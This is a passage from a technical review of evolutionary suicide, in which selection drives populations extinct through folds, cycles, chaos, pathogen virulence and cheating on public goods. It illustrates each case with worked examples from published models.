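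The proof relies on an unstated assumption in step 1 that a mutant's fitness is still well defined when the residents are gone. In *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, Boldin and Kisdi (2016) found exceptions among infectious diseases where that assumption fails.

Step 1 also fails at a fold, but there it fails because the residents are still common at the boundary and shape a mutant's environment.

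### Why a sudden drop is not enough

Selection also has to move the population towards the point where its density suddenly drops. In the Allee population from the first section, births per individual are bN/(1 + N) and deaths per individual are 0.2 + 0.2N, where N is the population's density. At the extinction boundary, where b = 0.8, the density is 1.

Suppose that b evolves and a mutant with b = 0.79 appears among residents at the boundary. Its birth rate is 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395 and its death rate is 0.4, so its numbers fall. The same is true of any type beyond the boundary, because by definition it has more deaths than births at every density, including that of the residents. Such a mutant therefore cannot invade if the residents affect it only through their density.

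If the mutant has a competitive advantage, so that each resident counts as only 0.95 of a competitor against it, its death rate falls to 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39. This is below its birth rate of 0.395, so the mutant spreads. Once it has displaced the residents, the advantage disappears and the population dies out.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen derived conditions at the bifurcation point that are necessary and sufficient for evolutionary suicide. The central condition is that a mutant's fitness must depend on the residents' strategy as well as on the state of the environment. They also showed that suicide cannot occur in Gurtin-MacCamy models, a standard family of age-structured models, so adding age classes alone does not make suicide possible.

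In the harvesting model, a mutant's fitness depends on the residents' strategy through the resource level. Two consumer populations of equal density can leave different amounts of resource, depending on how intensively they harvest. The mutant with s′ = 4.30 can spread because the residents harvest less intensively and have left it enough to live on. Direct competition between consumers makes fitness depend on consumer density as well as on the resource. Without it, the two states cannot merge in this way, although growing fluctuations can still end in extinction.

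Gyllenberg and Parvinen also built a model of body size that has the same structure as the calculation with b = 0.79. Dieckmann and Ferrière give its selection gradient as

g(x) = b′(x) × N\*/(1 + N\*) + βN\*

Here b(x) is fecundity, which is highest at an intermediate size, and β measures how strongly size affects contests. Above that intermediate size, b′(x) is negative, so growing larger reduces fecundity. But if β is large enough, the gradient is positive at every size and the population evolves past the fold.

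Thinning does not stop the escalation here, although it does in Kisdi's model. The Allee effect makes births depend on density, so as the population thins, the reduction in births from larger size shrinks along with the benefit. In the example with b = 0.8, N/(1 + N) is 0.5 at the boundary, so any loss in b lowers the birth rate by half as much.

### A fall to a lower stable state

Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi's model of evolutionary collapse, which the first section introduced, balances the growth rate r(x) of an uncrowded individual of size x against two kinds of loss:

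r(x) = aN + cN/(N² + d²)

The first term on the right represents crowding. The second can represent predation. Each individual's risk of predation is low when prey are very sparse or very abundant and highest in between, which gives the population its two stable densities.

With Dercole and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0.75), the upper state disappears when larger bodies have reduced r to about 0.61. The density then falls from about 2.85 to about 0.42, a loss of 85%. The selection gradient, r′(x) + βN, changes as abruptly. At β = 0.33, the benefit of a unit of extra size, βN, drops from about 0.94 to about 0.14. If a unit of extra size reduces r by an amount between those two values, selection for larger bodies turns into selection for smaller ones.

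Bodies then shrink and r recovers. When r reaches about 0.75, the lower state disappears, and the density jumps from about 0.85 to about 5.8. Larger bodies become advantageous again, so size and abundance can cycle indefinitely without any change in the outside environment.

The mutant that triggers the collapse does not benefit from it. A slightly larger mutant invades while density is high and pushes the residents from their high-density state to a low-density one. Its larger size is a disadvantage at low density, so it dies out and the residents remain. In evolutionary suicide, however, both types go extinct.

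Whether such a population collapses or dies out depends on the form of the predation term. In the model's simpler version, losses per individual keep rising as the population thins, and the lower state is zero. Dercole and colleagues remark that evolutionary suicide would then be almost unavoidable. Field data would rarely be precise enough at very low densities to distinguish the two versions, so a model that fits a species well when it is common may be a poor guide to whether the species would survive a collapse.

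Dercole and colleagues suggest Pacific sardines as a possible natural case. Fish scales in seabed sediments show that one species spent more than half of a long record at very low density, with rapid switches between scarcity and abundance. Climate or other ecological causes could also produce this pattern. A better test would be whether the fish changed in size as their numbers changed, which the scales might reveal.

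### Too few individuals leave home

The evolution of dispersal can also cause this kind of extinction, without fights or large bodies. In the model of Gyllenberg and colleagues, the evolving trait is the rate at which individuals leave their patch of habitat for another. Some die on the way. Occasionally a catastrophe kills everyone in a patch, and only immigrants can recolonise it. Dispersal therefore benefits the whole population but puts the dispersers at risk.

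Without catastrophes, every patch fills up and a disperser arrives somewhere no better than the place it left. Gyllenberg and colleagues proved that staying at home is then an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Catastrophes make leaving worthwhile because emptied patches offer room to grow.

In their simplest example, patches of every size have the same catastrophe rate, and local populations can grow from any density. The total population then declines smoothly to zero at both ends of the viable range of dispersal rates, so by the theorem, selection moves the dispersal rate away from both ends. With a catastrophe rate of 0.8 and a 0.5% risk of dying in transit, the viable range is 0 to 40, and the dispersal rate evolves to about 5.5.

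The outcome changes if small local populations are more vulnerable to catastrophes. In another example, the catastrophe rate is 1.8 for a nearly empty patch but 0.09 for a full one. A patch now needs steady immigration to grow out of danger, and if immigration drops too low, patches empty faster than others can refill them. The total population then collapses abruptly from a positive density to zero, which makes evolutionary suicide possible.

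What happens next depends on how dangerous the journey is:

- At a 5% risk of death, selection leads to a single stable dispersal rate, and the population is safe.
- At 11%, a second critical rate exists below the stable one. Populations that start above it evolve to the stable rate, while those that start below it evolve towards extinction.
- At about 11.75%, the two rates merge.
- At 12%, both have gone. Selection favours less dispersal at every viable rate, and the population evolves across the boundary.

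In the 5% and 11% cases, the density also drops abruptly at the boundary, but a population that starts with enough dispersal never reaches it.

When local populations have an Allee effect, selection for less dispersal can drive the whole population extinct. In one example, Gyllenberg and colleagues used the same growth function as for the resource in the harvesting model, with births of 18N/(1 + N) and deaths of 1 + 8N, so a local population below 0.125 shrinks unless immigrants arrive. When catastrophes are rare, dispersing is seldom advantageous, and selection reduces it. But catastrophes still empty some patches, and once dispersal is too low, the few immigrants that reach an emptied patch cannot lift its population over the threshold. Patches then empty one after another until none is occupied.

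Making catastrophes less frequent can therefore drive such a population extinct. Ecologists would normally expect the opposite, and a forecast that held dispersal fixed would not predict this danger. The effect requires some catastrophes, since without any the full patches persist. It also requires dispersal to be heritable and free to evolve towards very low rates. The model assumes infinitely many identical patches.

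### Prey that become too timid

In Matsuda and Abrams's model of timid prey, the evolving trait is foraging effort, c. Prey that forage more have more offspring but expose themselves to more predators. Vitale and Kisdi reanalysed the model. With the capture rate and the predators' handling time both set to 1, the growth rate per individual at prey density n is

B(c) − d − δn − cp/(1 + cn)

B(c) is the birth rate, d + δn is the death rate from other causes, and p is the fixed density of predators. The fraction 1/(1 + cn) is the share of predators that are searching rather than handling a catch.

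A mutant can change its own effort but not the number of predators that are searching, because the residents determine that. The selection gradient is therefore the extra births from more foraging minus the extra risk:

g(c) = B′(c) − p/(1 + cn\*)

One case in both papers has B(c) = c/(1 + c), d = 0.1, δ = 0.25 and p = 0.45. At an effort of 3, the equations give a prey density of about 1.73, with 16% of predators searching. The gradient is about −0.010, so slightly more cautious prey do better. As caution spreads, predators catch prey less often and spend more of their time searching. At an effort of 2, prey density falls to 1.22 and 29% of predators are searching. At an effort of about 1.58, density is 0.71, 47% are searching and the gradient has strengthened to −0.062. The stable and unstable states meet at this point, and any further increase in caution drives the prey extinct.

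Each animal was right to be careful given how many predators were searching, but its caution left more predators free to hunt its neighbours.

Prey that were much more timid could survive in this example. With an effort between about 0.33 and 0.67, a population can persist at a density of up to about 0.06, and selection within that range leads to a stable effort of about 0.5. But small mutations cannot take the population from an effort of 1.58 to 0.67, because no population can survive at the efforts in between.

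Vitale and Kisdi also settled which way the trait has to evolve. The fold can lie at the upper end of a range of viable efforts as well as at the lower end, so it might seem that prey could also forage themselves to death by becoming bolder. They proved that this cannot happen, whatever the shape of the birth-rate function. The proof compares two limits on the slope of B at the fold:

- For extinction to lie on the side of higher effort, the slope must be below δ/c².
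- For selection to favour higher effort, the slope must be above √(δp)/c.

A fold at a positive density requires c²p to be greater than δ. The lower limit on the slope, √(δp)/c, is then greater than the upper limit, so no slope can satisfy both conditions. For example, at an effort of 1.58, the slope would have to be above 0.21 and below 0.10. If the population would die out at higher effort, selection therefore favors lower effort.

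The result concerns the general level of foraging by prey. Vitale and Kisdi distinguish this from hiding when a predator is in sight, which would change the predation term and require a different model.

A more restrictive assumption is that the number of predators stays fixed while their prey disappear. Matsuda and Abrams justified this by making the predator a generalist that can live on other food. If the predator depends entirely on the evolving prey, its numbers fall along with the prey's, the fold disappears, and evolutionary suicide can no longer happen this way.

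Vitale and Kisdi added an alternative prey species and varied how much the predator gained from eating the evolving one. The result depended on the other parameters. In one example, extinction at a fold persisted until each captured prey contributed about 0.45 to the predator's reproduction. In another, it disappeared after only a small increase from zero. Extinction at a fold is therefore possible when the predator benefits from eating the evolving prey, but the fixed-predator version can't show how sensitive this result is to the size of that benefit.

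When the predator gained still more in the first example, it became numerous enough to drive out the alternative prey. The evolving prey was then its only food, and suicide was impossible. But selection still favoured caution, which reduced the number of predators until the alternative prey could return. That species then fed the predator again, and the cautious prey evolved to extinction. Vitale and Kisdi call this indirect evolutionary suicide.

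Vitale and Kisdi's extended model assumes that predators hunt the two species at different times or in different places. If predators search for both at once, the common species takes up their time and so protects the rare one. This removes the Allee effect, and Vitale and Kisdi found no fold in that case. To judge whether a timid species was at risk, a field biologist would therefore need to know how its predators divide their time, as well as what they eat.

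### Sexual populations and trait variation

Sexual populations, unlike those in these models, contain many types at once because each generation reshuffles its parents' genes. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated such a population to see whether this variation would prevent evolutionary suicide, and believed their analysis was the first of its kind.

The trait depends on ten genes and affects contests between individuals. Larger values win, but the carrying capacity peaks at 2,000 when the trait value is zero and falls along a bell curve on either side. An Allee effect halves the birth rate at a population of 200. With these settings, a population in which everyone has a trait value of 0 has an equilibrium of about 1,340 individuals. If everyone's value is instead near 1.5, the extinction boundary, about 160 individuals remain before the population disappears.

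Dieckmann and Ferrière ran the simulation with two kinds of inheritance. When each gene could take a continuous range of values, the population's trait values stayed close together. They evolved past 0, the trait value at which the population was largest, and reached the boundary, where the population died out much as a uniform one would have.

When each gene had only two variants, trait values were spread much more widely, and the population stayed near the extinction boundary for a while before it died out. Individuals with the highest trait values were already beyond it and contributed few offspring. Their losses reduced competition for the rest, so individuals with lower values reproduced better and partly replenished the population. Each generation, selection pushed the trait higher again.

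Variation also changes the population's size at a given average trait value, the position of the boundary and the strength of selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that it may occasionally reverse the selection gradient, so that the population evolves away from danger. A population with almost no heritable variation evolves very slowly, which Matsuda and Abrams saw as a possible safeguard. But slow evolution only delays extinction, because new mutations keep supplying variation and the direction of selection remains the same.

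The simulations compare two genetic systems under one set of ecological conditions, so they show that wide variation can delay extinction, but not how long the delay would usually be. Dieckmann and Ferrière nevertheless conclude that a threatened population hovering at the boundary depends on its less competitive members and will soon go extinct if it loses the variation they provide.

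## Extinction through fluctuations, continuous decline and interactions between species

In the harvesting model of the previous section, the steady states can merge and vanish only because consumers also compete directly with one another. Without that competition, selection becomes optimizing, meaning it always increases a single measure of the trait. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed in 2013 that a population can evolve to extinction even under optimizing selection, although earlier examples had suggested otherwise.

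### Why optimizing selection seemed safe

Selection is optimizing when the environment affects every type's fitness through a single quantity. Without direct competition, that quantity is the resource density N. A consumer population with harvesting intensity s grows at the rate 0.9sN − 0.1, so it stays constant when N is about 0.111/s. Residents with s = 0.15 therefore reduce the resource to 0.74. A mutant with s = 0.16 can grow when N is above 0.69, so it spreads and reduces the resource further.

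Each consumer that takes over can therefore survive on less of the resource than any of its predecessors. Ecologists call this Tilman's R\* principle. When several consumers depend on one resource, the type that can hold it at the lowest level excludes the rest. Evolution towards types that need less and less of the resource seems unlikely to end in extinction.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen had also proved that optimizing selection cannot drive a population to extinction through a merger of two steady states. In the harvesting model, this is because each value of s has only one break-even level, so there is no second steady state with consumers to merge with the first.

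But a break-even level only gives the density at which the populations could stand still. It does not guarantee that they will stay there.

### Cycles that widen until they vanish

The steady resource density falls to 0.5 when s reaches about 0.222. Above that density, crowding corrects small disturbances because a slight increase in the resource slows its growth. Below it, the Allee effect outweighs crowding, so a slight increase speeds up growth and a slight decrease slows it down. The steady state becomes unstable and the populations start to cycle, as consumers multiply and overharvest the resource, then starve until it recovers.

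At s ≈ 0.224 the cycle disappears, and almost every starting point leads to extinction. Consumers that compete directly can reach an intensity of 4.283 before this happens, but their density never exceeds about 0.3. Without direct competition, consumer density is about 4.5 when the cycles begin.

The cycle vanishes through a global bifurcation, which depends on where the populations travel over a full boom and crash. A fold, by contrast, is a local bifurcation, because the whole change is visible at densities close to the point where the two steady states meet. In a plot of consumer density against resource density, a dividing line separates the starting points that lead to recovery from those that lead to extinction. Below the critical intensity, a few consumers that arrive when the resource is at its maximum density multiply, overshoot and then settle into the cycle. At the critical intensity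 their path runs along the dividing line, and above that intensity it leads to extinction. The steady state in the middle still exists, with the resource at about half of its maximum density, but the populations move away from it after the slightest disturbance.

The R\* principle holds throughout. As Parvinen and Dieckmann put it, the most efficient consumer may be too efficient, and once the resource has collapsed, even the hardiest type has nothing to live on.

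### Booms that end below the Allee threshold

Selection in the harvesting model is still frequency-dependent, because a mutant's advantage changes with the resource density. Parvinen and Dieckmann's other example removes even that. It modifies a standard equation for populations that breed in separate generations, the Ricker model:

x(t+1) = s x(t)² e^(−k x(t))

Here x is the population density, s the evolving growth rate and k the strength of crowding. Each individual produces s x e^(−kx) offspring. This number is small when the population is sparse, for instance because mates are hard to find, and when it is crowded. A mutant whose s is 1% higher leaves 1% more offspring than the residents at every density, so selection always increases s, regardless of which types are common.

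With k = 1, a population can persist once s exceeds about 2.72, and its density is steady until s reaches about 6.7. After that it alternates between high and low values, and then becomes chaotic, fluctuating irregularly although nothing in the equation is random. The largest boom follows a density of 2, and the next generation pays for it:

| Growth rate s | Largest boom | Density one generation later | Allee threshold |
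|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.31 | 0.112 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.072 |
| 19.63 | 10.6 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

At s ≈ 19.63, the worst crash reduces the population exactly to the threshold. Above that value, a large enough boom eventually causes a crash that leaves too few survivors to recover. This is also a global bifurcation, in which the range of the chaotic fluctuations expands until it touches the unstable steady state. Meanwhile, the steady density that the population keeps overshooting rises from 3 when the fluctuations begin to about 4.5 at the extinction boundary.

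Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that theorists may have overlooked such extinctions because models of optimizing selection are often too simple to produce cycles or chaos. Real populations may also have some protection, since a disadvantage of faster growth could stop the escalation, and earlier work suggested that sexual reproduction makes chaos less likely.

The kind of extinction also depends on which individual trait is changing s. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, derived a model of this kind from the steps of harvesting a resource, finding a mate and producing eggs. Egg survival and harvesting effort both affect the same multiplying factor, and selection increases both. Rising egg survival can lead through chaos to evolutionary suicide, whereas rising harvesting effort only rescales the model, and the population eventually dies out by chance. In the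 Ricker equation, for example, a trait that doubled both s and k would halve every density but leave the pattern of booms and crashes unchanged.

### When selection calms fluctuations

Selection does not always make fluctuations worse. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that compete for separate sites, such as parasitic mites that attach to honey bees. Each animal encounters sites one at a time, sees how many others occupy each one, and either settles or keeps searching until time runs out. The evolving traits are its probabilities of settling at a site with no occupants, with one, with two, and so on.

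If animals can reproduce only when alone at a site, a population that settles wherever it lands can go through chaotic booms and crashes. Selection then favours animals that avoid occupied sites, and the population becomes stable. Most of the other cases also ended in stable populations, although lasting cycles could evolve when a lone occupant had far more offspring than each member of a pair.

Populations evolved to extinction only where there was a strong Allee effect. In one such case, a site produced offspring only if it held exactly two animals. The animals initially joined existing pairs readily, and fecundity was high enough to cause chaotic fluctuations in population size. Because a third arrival stopped a site from producing offspring, selection favoured animals that avoided existing pairs. Complete avoidance would have stabilised the population, but before that evolved, a boom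 led to a crash below the Allee threshold.

In another case, trios could also reproduce, but less well than pairs. Suppose each member of a pair has six offspring and each member of a trio has two. A searcher that joins a pair gains two offspring, which may be better than finding nothing, but the site's total output falls from 12 to 6. As joining became more common, the population's growth fell until its steady states merged and it died out. Here the individual's interest conflicted with the population's, whereas in the chaotic case selection was moving towards a strategy that would have been safe for both.

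Vitale and Kisdi extended Matsuda and Abrams's model of timid prey to predators whose numbers fluctuate. They found that a stable cycle can also disappear by merging with an unstable one, as two steady states do at a fold. The prey then evolve to extinction as before.

### Pathogens that take their hosts smoothly to zero

All these populations disappear from a density above zero, as the theorem in the previous section requires. Boldin and Kisdi found that evolving pathogens can instead reduce their hosts continuously to zero and disappear with them. In their models, each host's contact rate stays the same however rare hosts become. This is a reasonable approximation for sexually transmitted infections, because animals seek out mates, and for infections in herds, because herds occupy less ground as they shrink.

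The theorem assumes that a mutant's fitness is well defined even without residents. That assumption fails here because a strain's fitness depends on the fraction of hosts that are uninfected, which is zero divided by zero when there are no hosts. Fitness near extinction depends instead on x₀, the value this fraction approaches as the hosts disappear. x₀ can be well below 1, so a mutant strain in a tiny host population still faces strong competition from the resident strain. If contact rates fell to zero along with host numbers, the infection would die out first and the hosts would recover, unless they had an Allee effect of their own.

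The evolving trait is virulence α, the extra death rate of infected hosts. Two quantities decide the outcome:

V(α) = β(α)x₀ − μ₀ − α

D(α) = β′(α)x₀ − 1

V is the growth rate of a very sparse host population, β is the transmission rate, and μ₀ is the death rate from other causes. The extinction boundary is where V = 0, and D is the selection gradient there. Evolutionary suicide occurs if D and the slope of V have opposite signs at the boundary, so that selection moves virulence in the direction that harms the hosts.

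The slope of V equals D plus a term for the effect of virulence on the uninfected fraction. A rare mutant strain does not affect that fraction, so selection does not depend on this term.

In one of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, β = 10α/(1 + α), μ₀ = 0.01, and sparse hosts have offspring at a rate of 2 if healthy and 1 if infected. At an extinction boundary, where virulence is about 6.25, transmission increases by only 0.19 per unit of virulence. Since 73% of hosts are uninfected there, a more virulent strain would gain about 0.14 per unit in new infections but lose 1 through faster host deaths. D is therefore about −0.86, and milder strains spread.

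The slope of V is about +2.9, so milder strains are worse for the population. At a virulence of 6.5, about 14% of sparse hosts are infected and the population can grow at a rate of 0.92. At a virulence of 6, infected hosts live longer and infect more others. About 36% are infected, deaths from the disease more than double, and the population shrinks at a rate of 0.56.

In this example, strains that start out mild enough evolve to a stable virulence of about 0.84, and the hosts survive. The hosts are in danger when a pathogen starts out very virulent, as one that has just jumped from another species might, and becomes milder.

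Rising virulence can also drive hosts extinct. When Boldin and Kisdi raised the background death rate, μ₀, from 0.01 to 0.8, as a food shortage might, the stable virulence moved past an extinction boundary. Mild strains then evolved to be more virulent until the hosts died out. The higher background death rate led to extinction by changing which strains selection favoured, not by killing the hosts directly.

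In real populations, the contact rate does not stay constant down to the last few hosts. Boldin and Kisdi accept that for many infections the model holds only until hosts are very rare, when chance events are likely to drive them extinct. Adding transmission that depends on host density makes disease-driven extinction less likely, though it can still happen.

Genes that pass directly between individuals can spread somewhat like infections, but they do not necessarily drive the population extinct. In the model of Gárriz and Mirrahimi, the dominant trait can instead settle at a value where selection balances this transfer.

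### Extinctions that depend on another species

A species can also evolve to extinction because of a competitor. Many young fish compete for food with species that they will eat as adults. In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019), such a predator faces a trade-off because a body suited to eating small food when young is poorly suited to hunting later.

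If adults eat only the other species, they keep it scarce, which leaves plenty of the shared food for their young but little prey for themselves. Competition is therefore strongest among adults, and selection improves hunting at the expense of juvenile feeding. Eventually the juveniles feed so poorly that the predator population crosses a fold. The prey multiply and eat most of the shared food, and the community switches to a state without predators. A few predators that arrived later could not re-establish the population, because their young would starve.

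The trait can evolve in the opposite direction if adult predators also eat the shared food and have already eliminated the other species. Hunting is then useless, so selection improves juvenile feeding until hunting ability is almost gone. If the other species is the better competitor for food, it can then return and displace the predator. The predator population does not have to decline beforehand, because its competitor is absent while the trait evolves.

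Cannibalism prevented extinction in both cases. Adults that eat young of their own species still benefit from hunting when other prey are absent. Where adults depend on the other species, cannibalism weakens their control over that species, so juveniles face more competition and selection favours juveniles that feed better. Without cannibalism, some versions of the model stopped evolving just short of the fold, where a disturbance could still push the predator over it. Biologists have documented few trade-offs of this kind, one of them in Eurasian perch.

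A predator's survival can also depend on evolution in its prey. In the harvesting equations, a consumer dies out even when its resource is at full abundance if its harvesting intensity is below about 0.11. Prey that evolved defences strong enough to reduce the intensity below that level would starve the consumer while remaining abundant. Whether selection would take defence that far depends on how much defence reduces the prey's survival or reproduction in other ways. If the reduction is large, defence becomes a disadvantage as predators get rarer, and less defended prey spread again.

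Yamamichi and Miner (2015), in *Indirect evolutionary rescue*, modelled a rescue of this kind. Evolution in the prey saved a predator from an environmental change that would otherwise have eliminated it, because the prey faced a trade-off between defence and population growth. The result shows that prey evolution alone can determine whether a predator survives, but it is evidence that prey evolution can rescue a predator, not that it can starve one.

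### Partners that evolve to damage each other

Plants usually give carbon to the fungi in their roots and receive phosphorus in return. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) simulates the evolution of this exchange. Each partner needs both resources, and the scarcer one limits its growth. A partner can give away part of the resource it collects best, or take some of that same resource from the other. The taker already has plenty of this resource, but taking it slows the other partner's growth.

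The model's equations show why this can be advantageous. Suppose each organism collects its weaker resource at 80% efficiency. If neither takes resources from the other, both grow from 1 to about 357 over the model's ten time steps. If each takes resources at a rate of 20% of its own size per step, both reach only about 110. If only the plant raises its rate to 30%, it reaches about 187 and the fungus less than 8. The plant gains because a stunted fungus can take less phosphorus from it.

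A more damaging plant therefore has more offspring than other plants, and the same applies to fungi. If both escalate to 80%, neither can grow. Grasso and colleagues found that populations in which partners took from each other could escalate in this way until one or both went extinct.

They tested 231 combinations of uptake efficiencies. In 66% of them, evolution could reach a stable exchange that benefited both partners, while 25% had no stable strategy. Mutual benefit was always possible when neither efficiency exceeded 75%, since each organism then needed its partner more. Populations that started with members giving to each other tended to settle into stable exchange, even where populations that started with takers would have died out.

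Real plants and fungi can reward good partners and withhold resources from bad ones. The model leaves this out, so extinction may be easier to avoid in nature. The model also defines a population as extinct when none of its members grow during their lifetimes, which is a simpler criterion than counting births and deaths.

### Different warning signs

A population declines steadily before a fold, but managers cannot rely on such a decline to warn them of a global bifurcation. In the harvesting model without direct competition, consumers decline by only about 14% from their peak before the cycles begin. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that a change in the size or timing of fluctuations may be the better signal of a global bifurcation.

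The fluctuations may start early or very late. In the Ricker model, s almost triples between the first fluctuations and extinction. In the harvesting model, it increases by less than 1%, so a monitoring programme could easily miss the cycles or notice them too late. Many populations also fluctuate without any danger of evolutionary suicide. A trend towards deeper crashes is more informative than fluctuations alone, especially if biologists can estimate the density below which the population fails to recover.

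In Boldin and Kisdi's examples, the host population declines continuously to zero, so counting the hosts would reveal the decline long before extinction. A veterinarian who saw each infection becoming milder could still misjudge the cause. The share of animals infected would be a better guide, since it rises in these examples as the hosts approach extinction.

In a community, the species declining fastest may not be the first to disappear. In *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, Nguyen and Vural (2021) derived formulas for extinction times when species' effects on one another keep changing. In simulated communities of 100 species, a forecast based on current abundances and initial rates of decline predicted the time of the first extinction with an error of only 13%. But it identified the right species only 54% of the time, because many species began to crash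 at about the same time and changes elsewhere in the community accelerated some of the slower declines. A forecast that included these indirect effects identified the right species 93% of the time. That forecast requires measurements of how the species affect one another, which ecologists can rarely make for a whole community.

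## Cheating on public goods and the feedback from a shared resource

The consumers in the harvesting model destroy their resource by taking too much of it, but a population can also fail because its members stop making something they all need. Many bacteria release enzymes that digest food outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb the result. Biologists call such a shared product a public good. A cheater is a strain that benefits from the good while contributing less than others. Whether cheating ruins the population depends largely on how the cheater's advantage changes as the good runs out.

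### Soil microbes that make less and less enzyme

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) presents a soil model in which cells absorb dissolved carbon and use a fraction φ of it to make enzymes and the rest to grow. The enzymes turn solid organic matter into more dissolved carbon. In a well-mixed patch, every cell has equal access to that carbon, regardless of which cell made the enzymes.

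Let u be the rate at which cells absorb carbon, γ the efficiency with which they turn it into biomass, and m their death rate. A mutant that spends the fraction φ′ on enzymes then grows at the rate

f(φ′, φ) = (1 − φ′)γu − m

The residents determine u, so a mutant gains nothing from its own enzymes that its neighbours do not also gain. The selection gradient, −γu, is negative at every value of φ as long as there is any food, so selection keeps reducing enzyme production.

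Because the residents' growth rate is zero, the formula simplifies to m(φ − φ′)/(1 − φ). With the model's death rate of 0.0002 per hour, a mutant that spends 45% on enzymes among residents that spend 50% grows at 0.00002 per hour and doubles in about four years. Once it has taken over, the population can live on about 9% less dissolved carbon per cell. This resembles the R\* principle from the previous section, but here the winner also makes less of the enzyme that supplies the food, and eventually the enzymes release too little carbon for new cells to replace those that die.

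Abs and colleagues simulated a single patch of about ten cells that started with φ at 0.5. Without mutation, the populations generally survived the whole simulation. With mutation, most of the ten runs ended in extinction. Chance has a large effect in such a small population, so a mutant that makes more enzyme can occasionally take over, but enzyme production still tended to fall.

Small reductions in enzyme production can be more dangerous than complete cheating. A strain that makes no enzyme may starve wherever producers are scarce and die out before it spreads far, but one that makes slightly less does little local damage and so suffers little from it. Abs and colleagues therefore warn that a mechanism that protects producers from complete cheaters may not stop a gradual decline in enzyme production. In a version of the model with many patches, production persisted if strains stayed in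 separate patches and little dissolved carbon leaked between them.

### Contributions that fall below the level needed for survival

In the soil model, contributing never becomes worthwhile for the individual. In other models it can, because a contributor's return changes as the population thins. Parvinen's *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation* (2010) uses a public goods game, in which group members contribute to a pool, a fixed factor multiplies the pool, and everyone receives an equal share. With a factor of 3, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the contributor in a group of five, but 1.5 in a group of two. If cheating thins the population and groups become smaller, contributors can again get back more than they put in.

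Earlier models included only two types, full contributors and non-contributors, in which this feedback could let both persist. Parvinen let the contribution evolve in small steps. When the multiplication factor was low, selection kept reducing contributions until the population fell below an Allee threshold and died out. When it was higher, contributions evolved to an intermediate level and the population survived. A model with only two fixed types may therefore not show an extinction that gradual evolution would cause.

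Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann (2003), in *The adaptive dynamics of altruism in spatially heterogeneous populations*, modelled individuals that invest in helping their neighbours. Where helping evolved, more mobile individuals generally invested less in it. If the members of a population that cannot persist without such help start to move around more, selection may therefore reduce helping below the level the population needs to survive.

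### When a depleted resource changes the rewards

These models follow a population until it dies out. A second family of models keeps the population's size out of the equations and instead follows two quantities, the share of cooperators, x, and the state of a shared resource, n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Weitz, Eksin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons* (2016). Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, restate its equations in essentially this form:

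dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff)

dn/dt = εn(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x))

Cooperators restore the resource, and the rest of the population, the defectors, degrade it. θ is the ratio of a cooperator's restoring effect to a defector's degrading effect, and ε sets how fast the resource responds. The resource grows when the fraction of cooperators, x, exceeds 1/(1 + θ). For example, if a cooperator restores twice as much as a defector destroys, more than a third of the population has to cooperate.

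The payoffs are a blend of two games, one for a full resource and one for a depleted resource. Suppose that defection pays when the resource is full, by an extra G against a cooperator and an extra H against another defector. When the resource is depleted, let cooperation pay an extra A against a cooperator and an extra B against a defector, where either number may be negative. The difference in payoff is then

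(1 − n) × (Ax + B(1 − x)) − n × (Gx + H(1 − x))

The outcome depends mainly on B, which decides whether a few cooperators can spread among defectors once the resource is gone. The following examples use G = 2, H = 1 and θ = 2:

| A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | Defectors take over and the resource collapses |
| −3 | 1 | A quarter of the population cooperates, which is too few, and the resource collapses |
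| 1 | 1 | The resource settles at about 43%, with a third of the population cooperating |
| 2 | 1 | The resource and cooperation cycle indefinitely, and the size of the cycle depends on the starting point |
| 3 | 1 | The swings grow until the resource alternates between nearly full and nearly empty |

In general, the resource collapses if either B or A + θB is negative. Otherwise, it settles at an intermediate level if A/B is less than G/H and oscillates more and more widely if A/B is greater. These growing oscillations are the "oscillating tragedy" of the title. When the resource is plentiful, defectors spread and deplete it. Cooperators then spread, the resource recovers, and defectors gain the advantage again. The conditions don't include the resource speed ε, so it affects the timing but not the outcome.

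The soil microbes correspond to the first row, because their cheaters keep their advantage however scarce the food becomes. But "collapse" means different things in the two kinds of model. In the equations of Weitz and colleagues, x is only a share, so a population of defectors persists with an exhausted resource. The resource also approaches zero without reaching it, and a few cooperators can always revive it if the payoffs allow. A real fishery or bacterial culture may have a threshold below which it cannot recover, and a wide oscillation could push it below that threshold.

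### Players who respond to each other

The individuals in these equations either always cooperate or never do. Mandal and colleagues let them respond to a partner they meet repeatedly. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. The model uses payoffs averaged over infinitely many rounds, but Mandal and colleagues note that payoffs reach 95% of their final values in fewer than ten rounds.

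Both probabilities evolve by adaptive dynamics, while the resource changes at the rate

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (p + q − 1)

In the simplest game, a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. Selection then increases both p and q if p − q is greater than c/b, and reduces both if it is smaller. The difference p − q measures how much a player's cooperation depends on the partner's, and a mutant gains from being more cooperative only if partners reciprocate enough.

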